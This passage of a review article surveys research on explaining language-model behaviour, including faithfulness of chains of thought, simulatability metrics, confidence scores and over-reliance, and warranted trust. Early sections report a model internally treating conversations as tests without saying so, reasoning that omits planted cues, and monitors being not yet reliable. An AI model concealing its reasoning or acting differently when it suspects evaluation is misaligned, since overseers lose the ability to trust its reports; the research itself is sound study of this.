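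Translating activations into text looks more tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a language model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding. It does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, though they became more informative during training. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented a conversation as a test, although the model's written output never mentioned one.

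Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Lindsey says the work has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only the written reasoning may therefore miss more of what determines its answers.

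### Explanations in a model's own words

A language model can also explain its answers in ordinary language, either in a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the answer, or in a post-hoc explanation written after it. Because the chain of thought comes first, readers might expect it to reflect what determined the answer.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's written reasoning often doesn't reveal what led to its answer. They planted cues in multiple-choice questions, for example by arranging the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The cues led GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 towards wrong answers and cut their accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' reasoning regularly left out the cue and justified the wrong answer on other grounds. Someone who believed that reasoning would expect the same answer without the cue, and would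 often be wrong.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, measured the mistaken expectations that a model's explanations can give readers about its other answers. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It said yes and explained that the sandwich contains pork, which people in a Muslim-majority country seldom eat. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to get there too, but when asked, it said that it isn't.

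For each explanation, a language model wrote several related questions, and crowd workers judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied to each one. Precision is the share of those implied answers that the model actually gives. If an explanation implies answers to six of ten questions and the model gives five of them, the explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. An explanation can achieve high precision by implying very little, so the researchers also measured generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions an explanation covers. An explanation based on the claim that humans don't eat meat covers a wider range of questions than one based on the claim that Muslims don't eat pork.

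Precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%. Chains of thought did not do substantially better than post-hoc explanations. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, meaning how correct and coherent people found an explanation. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to win human approval may not make their explanations more useful for prediction.

The 80% is hard to interpret because the experiment had no condition without explanations. If GPT-4 usually gets such questions right, people could predict many of its answers just by knowing the facts. But the content of the explanations did matter. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

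### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They also wanted a test that would remain useful, because planted cues sway newer models less and less often, which leaves tests like Turpin's with less to detect.

Mayne and colleagues studied 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered questions with two possible answers about records in seven datasets and explained its answers. The questions included whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, and what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. For the counterfactuals, the researchers chose other records from the same dataset that differed from the original in no more than two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Using real records avoided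 the medically impossible patients that automatic editing can produce. The study used 1,000 pairs of records from each dataset, 7,000 in all.

Five language models took the place of human users. Each of these predictors saw the first record, the model's answer to it and the second record, and predicted the model's answer to the second. It made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure is:

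normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% with them. The gain is (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27, so the explanations remove about 27% of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means the explanations make predictions less accurate. Dividing by the original error rate makes gains from different starting points comparable, so a rise from 90% to 93% and one from 50% to 65% both count as 0.30.

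All 18 models' explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. These are results for some of them:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
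| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |

Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but the closed models showed no such trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain. Some prediction errors were unavoidable because a model may give different answers to the same question. For Qwen 3 32B, even a predictor that always gave the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalized gain of only 77.8%.

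The last column gives the share of cases in which the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, a driverless car had to either go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that it would not take active measures because the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, again sacrificing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

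Moral dilemmas of this kind gave the lowest average gain, 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Explanations from every Gemma model made predictions about the dilemmas worse, and for Gemma 3 12B the gain was −30.4%. In the income and breast-cancer questions, however, Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were hiding social bias. Misleading explanations about income were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race or sex.

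An explanation might help a predictor just by making sensible remarks about heart disease, without revealing how this particular model works. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models', so models with no access to the GPT-5 models' workings provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

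Explanations also reduced one kind of error. Without them, predictors often expected a small difference between two records to change the model's answer when it didn't. With explanations, one predictor's rate of this error fell from 35% to 18% of the cases where the answer stayed the same.

Gains of this size are useful, but they measure only how well predictors anticipate a model's answers. A correct prediction counts the same whether the model's diagnosis is right or wrong.

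### Simulators that can do without the explanation

Language models are much cheaper than human participants, but their predictions also draw on prior knowledge. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) examined how much a language model's success as a simulator depends on the explanations. The simulator saw some of a text classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and predicted the classifier's outputs on new texts. The classification tasks included sorting biographies by profession.

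The classifier was right on half of the test cases, as in Hase and Bansal's study, so a simulator that always gave the correct category would score 50%. Yet simulators given only the task and the names of the categories scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Presumably many models misclassify the same ambiguous texts in the same way.

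Explanations raised the scores only slightly, and their quality seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method linked the category "dentist" to terms such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another only contrasted it with academic words such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Both led to the same average score, 71.2%. Poché and colleagues suspect that simulators mainly use their own judgement to classify the texts instead of working out what the classifier would do. They add that their results don't prove that simulators ignore the explanations, which made the clearest difference when the texts were hard to classify.

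An earlier version of the test hid the category names to prevent this shortcut, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". Poché and colleagues then gave simulators a deliberately empty explanation that contained only the hidden name. It beat every real method, because a simulator that could match "surgeon" to "Class_0" could go back to sorting the biographies itself. The researchers recommend including an empty explanation like this in any such test, using several simulators, and choosing more cases that the classifier gets wrong.

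Mayne and colleagues' measure is less vulnerable to the first problem, because it subtracts how well predictors do without an explanation. But an explanation can still raise the score by helping predictors with the task in general, rather than by giving them insight into the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found signs of this in a reading test. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages.

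Chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by only about 3 to 4.5. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced an answer added 10 to 17 points, and quoting single words added almost nothing. A more fluent account of the evidence, rewritten by another language model, added only about two points. Llama 3's chains of thought added 24 points to predictions of its own answers and 18 to predictions of the other models' answers, so much of the useful information they gave GPT-5-mini was evidently about the passage rather than about Llama 3.

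### Odd behaviour in real conversations

Unlike tidier tests based on medical records or reading passages, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to prompts that mostly came from real users. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the code returns values from 2 to 11. After an automated investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the misleading names were probably the cause.

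Thousands of such investigations provided claims for a prediction test. A predictor read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the chance that the claim was true. One claim might be that renaming the parameters would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

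Claude Opus 4.8 made its predictions either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading the model's activations: sparse autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders, or activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for both models studied, and also when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

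The tools usually detected both the feature and the behaviour, but rarely the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims in which the edit had changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model. Such a quirk often shows up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour, such as a parameter name, is already in the conversation, so finding it in the activations gives the predictor little new information.

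This negative result applies to tools that read activations, not to models' own explanations. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The researchers also found no evidence that a model has special access to its own workings. When they trained two models to predict the effects of such edits, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Mayne and colleagues had found a small advantage for self-explanations, but their test involved no training and compared written explanations. Together, the two studies suggest that any special access is slight.

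### From machine simulators to human users

Hong and Roth (2026) tested people directly in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, with or without its explanation, and predicted its answer to an altered version of the question. Each of the 50 questions had seven altered versions, which typically replaced a word with a related one or changed "all" to "some". Two language models did the same task on a larger set.

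Explanations improved the predictions of both people and machines. Participants' written comments suggested that they used the explanations to form their predictions. This is better evidence about users than any result from machine simulators alone, though it concerns short factual questions and a model from 2023.

Explanations helped the machine judges by different amounts, depending on the judge and the kind of alteration. Accuracy rose by about 0.31 on average for the weaker judge and 0.15 for the stronger one. Part of this gain may reflect a greater willingness to guess. Without explanations, the weaker judge's accuracy on one kind of question was only 0.405, worse than a coin toss, probably because judges could decline to answer and lost credit when they did. Hase and Bansal had required an answer to every question for a similar reason.

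Chen and colleagues provide further evidence that machines can stand in for people. They compared GPT-4's judgments with those of their crowd workers, using a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 and a human scored 0.49, and two humans scored 0.50. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a substitute for a person as another person would be, but people did not agree very closely with each other. For example, workers disagreed about an explanation that compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some thought it implied how the model would answer a question about turtles and sharks, while others thought it implied nothing because it didn't mention either animal's lifespan.

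A machine simulator's success shows that an explanation contains information that helps to predict the model, but it is harder to say how much a human user would gain from that information. People may have more to learn from explanations because they are less familiar with how language models answer. Among Mayne and colleagues' predictors, Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations and gained 4.8 percentage points with them, while Qwen 3 32B started at 65.0% and gained 11.9 points.

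However, a person may not take in everything that a machine can. Three of Mayne and colleagues' machine predictors each made more than 120,000 pairs of predictions and were given the relevant explanation each time. Hase and Bansal's students had only 16 explained cases to learn from before the forward test, and some reported trouble remembering what they had learned.

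## Explanations, confidence scores and human decisions, 2019 to 2026

Someone who can predict a model's output still has to decide whether to act on it. Many researchers have tested how well people make this decision by giving them advice from a classifier or a similar decision aid, adding an explanation or a confidence score, and counting how many of their decisions were right.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), or 2.3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points. Working together produced gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better.

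Many early experiments on explanations used an AI that was far more accurate than the participants. In one by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. In such an experiment, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their accuracy, even if they understand nothing. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier results of this kind and found that in every one the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. A fairer test needs people and a model of similar accuracy, so that neither copying the advice nor ignoring it works well.

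### Following the confidence score

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to guess from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as occupation and years of education, and how many people out of ten with the same attribute earned that much. They practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 more, first alone and then with a model's help. Each right answer earned them five cents and each wrong one cost them two. On these cases, people alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. (The model was normally right 84% of the time, but the researchers included more uncertain cases than usual.)

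Half of the participants saw a confidence score, which was how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. They switched to the model's answer much more often when the score was high, especially above eight. Participants who didn't see the score switched about equally often whatever the model's confidence (F(4, 256) = 15.8, p < 0.001 for the difference in pattern). The score had the same effect on participants who had to hand a case over to the model without seeing its answer. Switching is a form of reliance, so the experiment shows that people adjusted their behaviour, although Zhang and colleagues call this trust calibration.

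However, their decisions were no more accurate. People also found the model's low-confidence cases hard, and they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so a participant who rejected a low-confidence prediction had no better answer to replace it with. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so there were few answers to change. In the example of the bank's 100 loan applications, the officer could improve on the model only through the ten that she alone got right, and the census task probably had too few cases that only the person got right. The researchers tried to create some by giving half of the participants a model that did not use marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling them so. But that model was almost as accurate as the full one (83% against 84%), so knowing the extra fact gave people little to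 correct.

Confidence labels did improve decisions in an experiment presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered a puzzle, saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. They believed the advice came from an AI, but the researchers had scripted it to be right on ten puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles.

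On eight of the puzzles, advice was labelled high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. Accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after people saw the advice (95% confidence interval 18 to 23). On seven others, the labels were reversed, and accuracy rose by only 2 points (0 to 4).

The misleading labels did harm mostly by making people reject good advice. For people who started with a wrong answer and received right advice, Fregosi and colleagues calculated a ratio that is above 1 when more of them kept the wrong answer than changed to the right one. It was 0.54 when the labels matched the advice and 6.29 when they did not. A similar ratio, comparing people who gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice with those who kept it, rose from 0.14 to 0.46. It was still below 1, so most of these people kept the right answer even when the wrong advice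 came with high confidence.

These labels gave better information than a calibrated score normally does. On the eight matching puzzles, "high" always meant right and "low" always meant wrong, whereas a calibrated model that is 80% confident is wrong one time in five. Everyone was also given the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The contrast with the census experiment still makes sense, because people could solve only about a quarter of the puzzles alone, and a confident right answer usually gave them a solution they would not have found.

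Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label matched the advice made much less difference to their ratings (2.21 against 2.09). People may therefore find a model useful just because it always reports high confidence. However, Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy, because people don't interpret probabilities perfectly.

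### Warning people about a model's limits

Designers can also tell people about a model's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 members of the UK public in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Each participant rated 15 predictions by a model that judges from a photograph whether a skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each photograph came with a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how closely the case resembled the model's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction.

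One group received only minimal information beforehand. Three others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. A fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output, even though the lesion was the same.

People who had seen this demonstration of the model's flaws trusted its predictions slightly more than people with minimal information, 0.73 against 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither group differed significantly in trust from the three that saw only examples. Perhaps openness about the flaws made the model's other outputs more believable, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

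Ventura and colleagues also measured the gap between each person's trust and the model's actual performance. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in this gap, while the introduction explained only about 3% more. Part of the 31% arises because the model did better on some sets than on others, so the gap would vary even if everyone always gave the same rating. The set explained only 6.4% of the variation in trust itself, which is a better measure of how much people responded to the cases.

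Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they were not told the true diagnoses. They also made no medical decisions, so the study measured trust but not reliance.

### Explanations that raise acceptance

People can see from a confidence score that a prediction is doubtful, but an explanation might also help them see why. Zhang and colleagues tested explanations with nine more people on the census task. Instead of a score, these participants saw bars showing how far each fact had moved the prediction towards a high or a low income. They switched to the model's answer about as often as people with no extra information (p = 0.66), and no more often when the model was confident than when it was not.

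Nine people are too few to rule out a benefit, but the researchers suggest a plausible reason for the failure. Participants could have added up the bars to work out the model's confidence, since a total near zero meant that the model was unsure. They may instead have checked whether the main reasons looked sensible. Marital status is a sensible reason to predict a high income, and it was often among the main reasons whether or not the model was confident.

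Bansal and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,626 recruits and about 100 people in each condition. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers chose the reviews and questions so that the model would be about as accurate as people. The model got 84% of the reviews right, while people in pilot studies got 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews right. On the LSAT questions, the model scored 65% and people 67%. Participants judging reviews earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the model.

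Some participants worked alone, some saw the model's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME picked out the words that most supported the model's answer, and the screen highlighted them. For the LSAT questions, the researchers wrote short arguments for the answer.

People who saw only the model's answer and confidence score got 89% of the beer reviews right, compared with 84% for the model alone and 82% for people alone. This complementary performance, in which people and the model together do better than either alone, also occurred with the book reviews and LSAT questions. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews, people who also saw highlighted words got 88% right (p = 0.24 for the difference).

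For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the model's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations therefore raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, which their average accuracy didn't show. Suppose a model is right on 84 reviews out of 100, and explanations persuade a person to accept two more of its right answers and two more of its wrong ones. Her total score doesn't change, but she catches two fewer of the model's 16 mistakes.

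Book reviews were an exception, with explanations raising accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. The model made most of its mistakes on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have noticed the mistakes and become wary. About 30% of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those answering LSAT questions.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations that changed with the model's confidence. When the model was unsure, the screen showed evidence for the two most likely answers instead of one. People then agreed less with uncertain predictions, but they did not make significantly better decisions, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. Explanations chosen by one of the researchers instead of LIME did no better. But on beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw them found the AI's help useful, compared with 57%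 of those who saw only the confidence score.

Accepting more advice does not necessarily make people more confident in their decisions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), AI advice slightly raised participants' confidence in their answers, but explanations did not raise it further.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. As a remedy, the researchers borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine. These are steps that interrupt a quick judgment and make people think, such as having a doctor go through a checklist or pause before settling on a diagnosis.

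In one experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time; otherwise it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing another. Its explanation listed possible replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each.

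Two simple designs showed the suggestion and the explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three other designs forced people to think. They had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. These are the average scores:

| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
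| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Also chose the best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Also chose it when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, designs that forced people to think reduced the share who removed the ingredient it suggested from 64% to 48% (p = 0.003). But people with no AI still did far better on those questions, and the forcing designs did not significantly improve scores over the whole set, apparently because they led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. People using them scored 57% overall and 27% on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong, so they must have scored about 67% on the rest. The same calculation gives 72% for the simple designs.

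Users also rated the forcing designs worse, though by less than the paper's summary suggests. They found them more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust was slightly lower (3.72 against 3.91), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. The stronger evidence is a correlation: the more people trusted and liked a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong.

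Buçinca and colleagues found that the effects also depended on how much participants enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Among those who enjoy it more, the forcing designs cut over-reliance from 77% to 57%, but these participants trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the simple ones. Among the others, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant, and trust did not change.

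The results also suggest caution about simulation tests. People who must predict a model's output from an explanation have to pay attention to the explanation, while people making real decisions can ignore it. Buçinca and colleagues therefore expect simulation tests to give more optimistic results than real decisions would.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is often a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against what they gain by being right.

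A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a participant earns a bonus B for each right answer, and the AI is right 80% of the time. By copying it, she earns 0.8 × B on average with no effort. If she can always get the right answer by checking the AI's answer or by solving the problem herself, doing so is worthwhile when

cost of effort < 0.2 × B

With a 50-cent bonus, a person using an AI should solve the problem or check the AI's answer herself if doing so takes less than 10 cents' worth of effort. An easy problem might take 5 cents' worth of effort to solve, so she will solve it with or without an explanation. A hard problem might take 40 cents' worth to solve but only 5 cents' worth to check with a good explanation, so the explanation stops her from copying the AI. If the explanation takes 15 cents' worth of effort to follow, she will copy the AI anyway.

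The researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a highlighted path through the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to over-reliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) or medium ones (25 by 25). In large mazes (50 by 50), it reduced over-reliance and people's accuracy rose. The estimated reduction in over-reliance was 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, with a 95% probability of lying between 0.89 and 2.76.

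In the second experiment, another group received the path as written directions, such as "left, up, right". The directions contained the same information as the highlighted path but were harder to follow. Over-reliance was higher than with the highlighted path and no lower than with no explanation. A third experiment made mistakes easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

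When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, the 114 participants over-relied on the AI less. In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

The framework may explain the earlier failures. Judging a review may be so easy that an explanation saves no effort, while an argument about an LSAT question may take as long to assess as the question takes to answer. Forcing people to wait or to answer first makes relying on the AI less convenient. These are interpretations after the fact, but the maze experiments tested the same idea directly.

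Mazes are also an unusually favourable case. Every explanation of a wrong answer contained visible proof that the answer was wrong, which explanations in practice seldom do. Participants had nothing important at stake, and some enjoyed solving the mazes.

### Explanations that verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation can lead to complementary performance only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A person who can't check an answer without solving the whole problem has to trust it blindly or ignore it. If she can check it quickly, she accepts the right answers and spends her effort on the wrong ones, so she and the AI together can do better than she would alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

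Fok and Weld compare the maze path to a class of problems in computer science that seem slow to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. For example, it can take a very long search to colour a large network of points with three colours so that no two connected points match, but you can check a finished colouring by looking at each connection once. Similarly, a reader can check the answer to a factual question when it comes with a passage from a trusted source that contains the answer.

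Highlighted words in a review show what influenced a model's rating, but a reader has to finish the review to know whether the rating is right. For example, a model might rate a beer review as positive and highlight "crisp" and "refreshing", even though the review ends with the writer pouring the beer down the sink. Loan decisions are even harder to check. When the bank tells the loan officer that Carla's late payments lowered her score, the explanation is true, but the officer can't use it to verify whether she would repay.

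On this view, faithfulness is largely irrelevant to people making decisions. The explanation of Carla's score is perfectly faithful but doesn't help anyone verify the score, whereas an encyclopedia passage can help someone verify an answer even if the model never used it. Fok and Weld limit the claim to decisions about individual cases, and accept that faithful explanations may help developers find faults in a model.

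They sorted 29 published results by whether the explanations allowed verification:

| | Complementary performance | Unclear | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation allows verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation does not | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, the person and the AI together did better than either alone, but they also did so without explanations. Two of these cases come from experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

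The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results they already knew, and some of the classifications are debatable. For example, they judged that written arguments for LSAT answers do not allow verification but that interactive arguments for other multiple-choice answers do. A stricter test would have independent judges classify the explanations before anyone ran the experiments.

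The argument accounts well for several of the failures. The bars in the census experiment could not show whether a person earned more than $50,000, and visible weights could not show what an apartment was worth. The argument also fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that highlights a researcher chose for the reviews helped no more than LIME's. With either kind of highlight, people still had to read the review to check the rating.

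However, verification alone cannot explain the maze results. The highlighted path let people verify the answer in mazes of every size, but it reduced over-reliance only in the largest. A bigger bonus also reduced over-reliance without making any answer easier to verify. To explain these results, one needs to know how much effort an explanation saves people in checking the answer and how much they care about being right. The argument also does little to explain why the participants who had to think first caught more mistakes, since they saw the same explanations as the others. It also gives no reason to expect that highlighted words would help people when the model misjudged a book review.

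Complementary performance does not always require verification. In all three of Bansal and colleagues' tasks, people who saw only the model's answer and its confidence score outperformed both the model and people working alone, even though a confidence score can't prove that an answer is right. It is unclear how much the score contributed, because no group saw the model's answers without it.

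## When trust is warranted: definitions from 2021 onwards

In several of these experiments, explanations made people more willing to accept a model's advice without making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Whether that is progress depends on what people's trust should be based on. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call trust warranted only if it is caused by the model's actual ability to do its job.

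### Vulnerability, anticipation and contracts

Jacovi and colleagues start from trust between people. Ana trusts Ben if she believes he will act in her interest and she accepts being vulnerable to what he does. Because trust requires vulnerability, a loan officer can trust a credit-scoring model only if she would mind a default and understands that the score could be wrong.

This condition excludes much research. If participants can see the answer for themselves, they don't depend on the model, so asking whether they trust it reveals little. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven sets of language tasks that researchers often use to test interpretable models. They asked how much reading each task took and whether a mistake would harm anyone. Only two or three of the seven seemed suitable for studying trust, including one in which people must work out what a long clinical trial report found.

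On this account, the goal of trust is to anticipate what others will do, so that people can plan around it. Someone can trust a model without being able to anticipate its behaviour, but then the trust has not achieved its goal.

To say which behaviour a person wants to anticipate, Jacovi and colleagues consider a model that is right only 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Suppose it judges 200 loan applications and gets 100 right, no better than tossing a coin. An explanation then reveals that it is right about 90 of the 100 applicants with salaries but only 10 of the 100 who are self-employed. An officer who gets 70% right in both groups on her own can now follow the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others. She gets 90 + 70 = 160 right, compared with 140 alone. (Doing the opposite of what the model advises for the self-employed would bring her to 180.)

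The model is no more accurate than before, but the officer now knows when to believe it. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its average accuracy than on seeing what separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They add that a calibrated confidence score could have the same effect, so the example is not a reason to prefer explanations.

Correctness is only one thing that people may expect of a model. Jacovi and colleagues call each such expectation a contract, and argue that trust in AI is always trust in a particular contract. Their definitions, slightly simplified, are:

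- A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person trusts the model with respect to that contract if they believe it is trustworthy in this sense and accept vulnerability to its actions.

A loan officer may trust the bank's formula to predict repayment, while Carla, who was denied a loan because of it, doesn't trust it to treat her fairly. Their views are compatible because they concern different contracts. A contract also applies to a particular context, since a medical model may fulfil it for patients like those in its training data but not for others. Jacovi and colleagues want developers to state which contracts their models fulfil, so that users don't assume others. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) calls the full set of a system's contracts its "trustworthiness profile".

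### Trust with the right cause

Companies with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a person who trusts a model because its interface looks professional will often get the good predictions they expect. Jacovi and colleagues still call this trust unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the predictions got worse.

They propose a test based on this idea. A researcher measures people's trust in a model, changes the model's actual trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it, and measures people's trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of the trust was warranted.

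Suppose two groups of loan officers both rate their trust in a model at 80 out of 100. One group sees a polished display, and the other sees how the model's recent predictions turned out. Without telling the officers, the bank then replaces the model, which was right 90% of the time, with one that is right 60% of the time. If trust falls to 79 in the first group and to 55 in the second, the first group's trust was almost entirely unwarranted.

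Tim Miller, one of the four researchers, later applied the test to studies of explanations. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, argues that a rise in trust means nothing unless the researcher knows whether the model deserved it. He sums up the possibilities in a table:

| | Trustworthy model | Untrustworthy model |
|---|---|---|
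| Trusted | Warranted trust | Unwarranted trust |
| Distrusted | Unwarranted distrust | Warranted distrust |

The table omits the causal condition, which Miller gives in the text. A person who trusts a good model because of its attractive screen falls in the top left cell, even though that trust is unwarranted.

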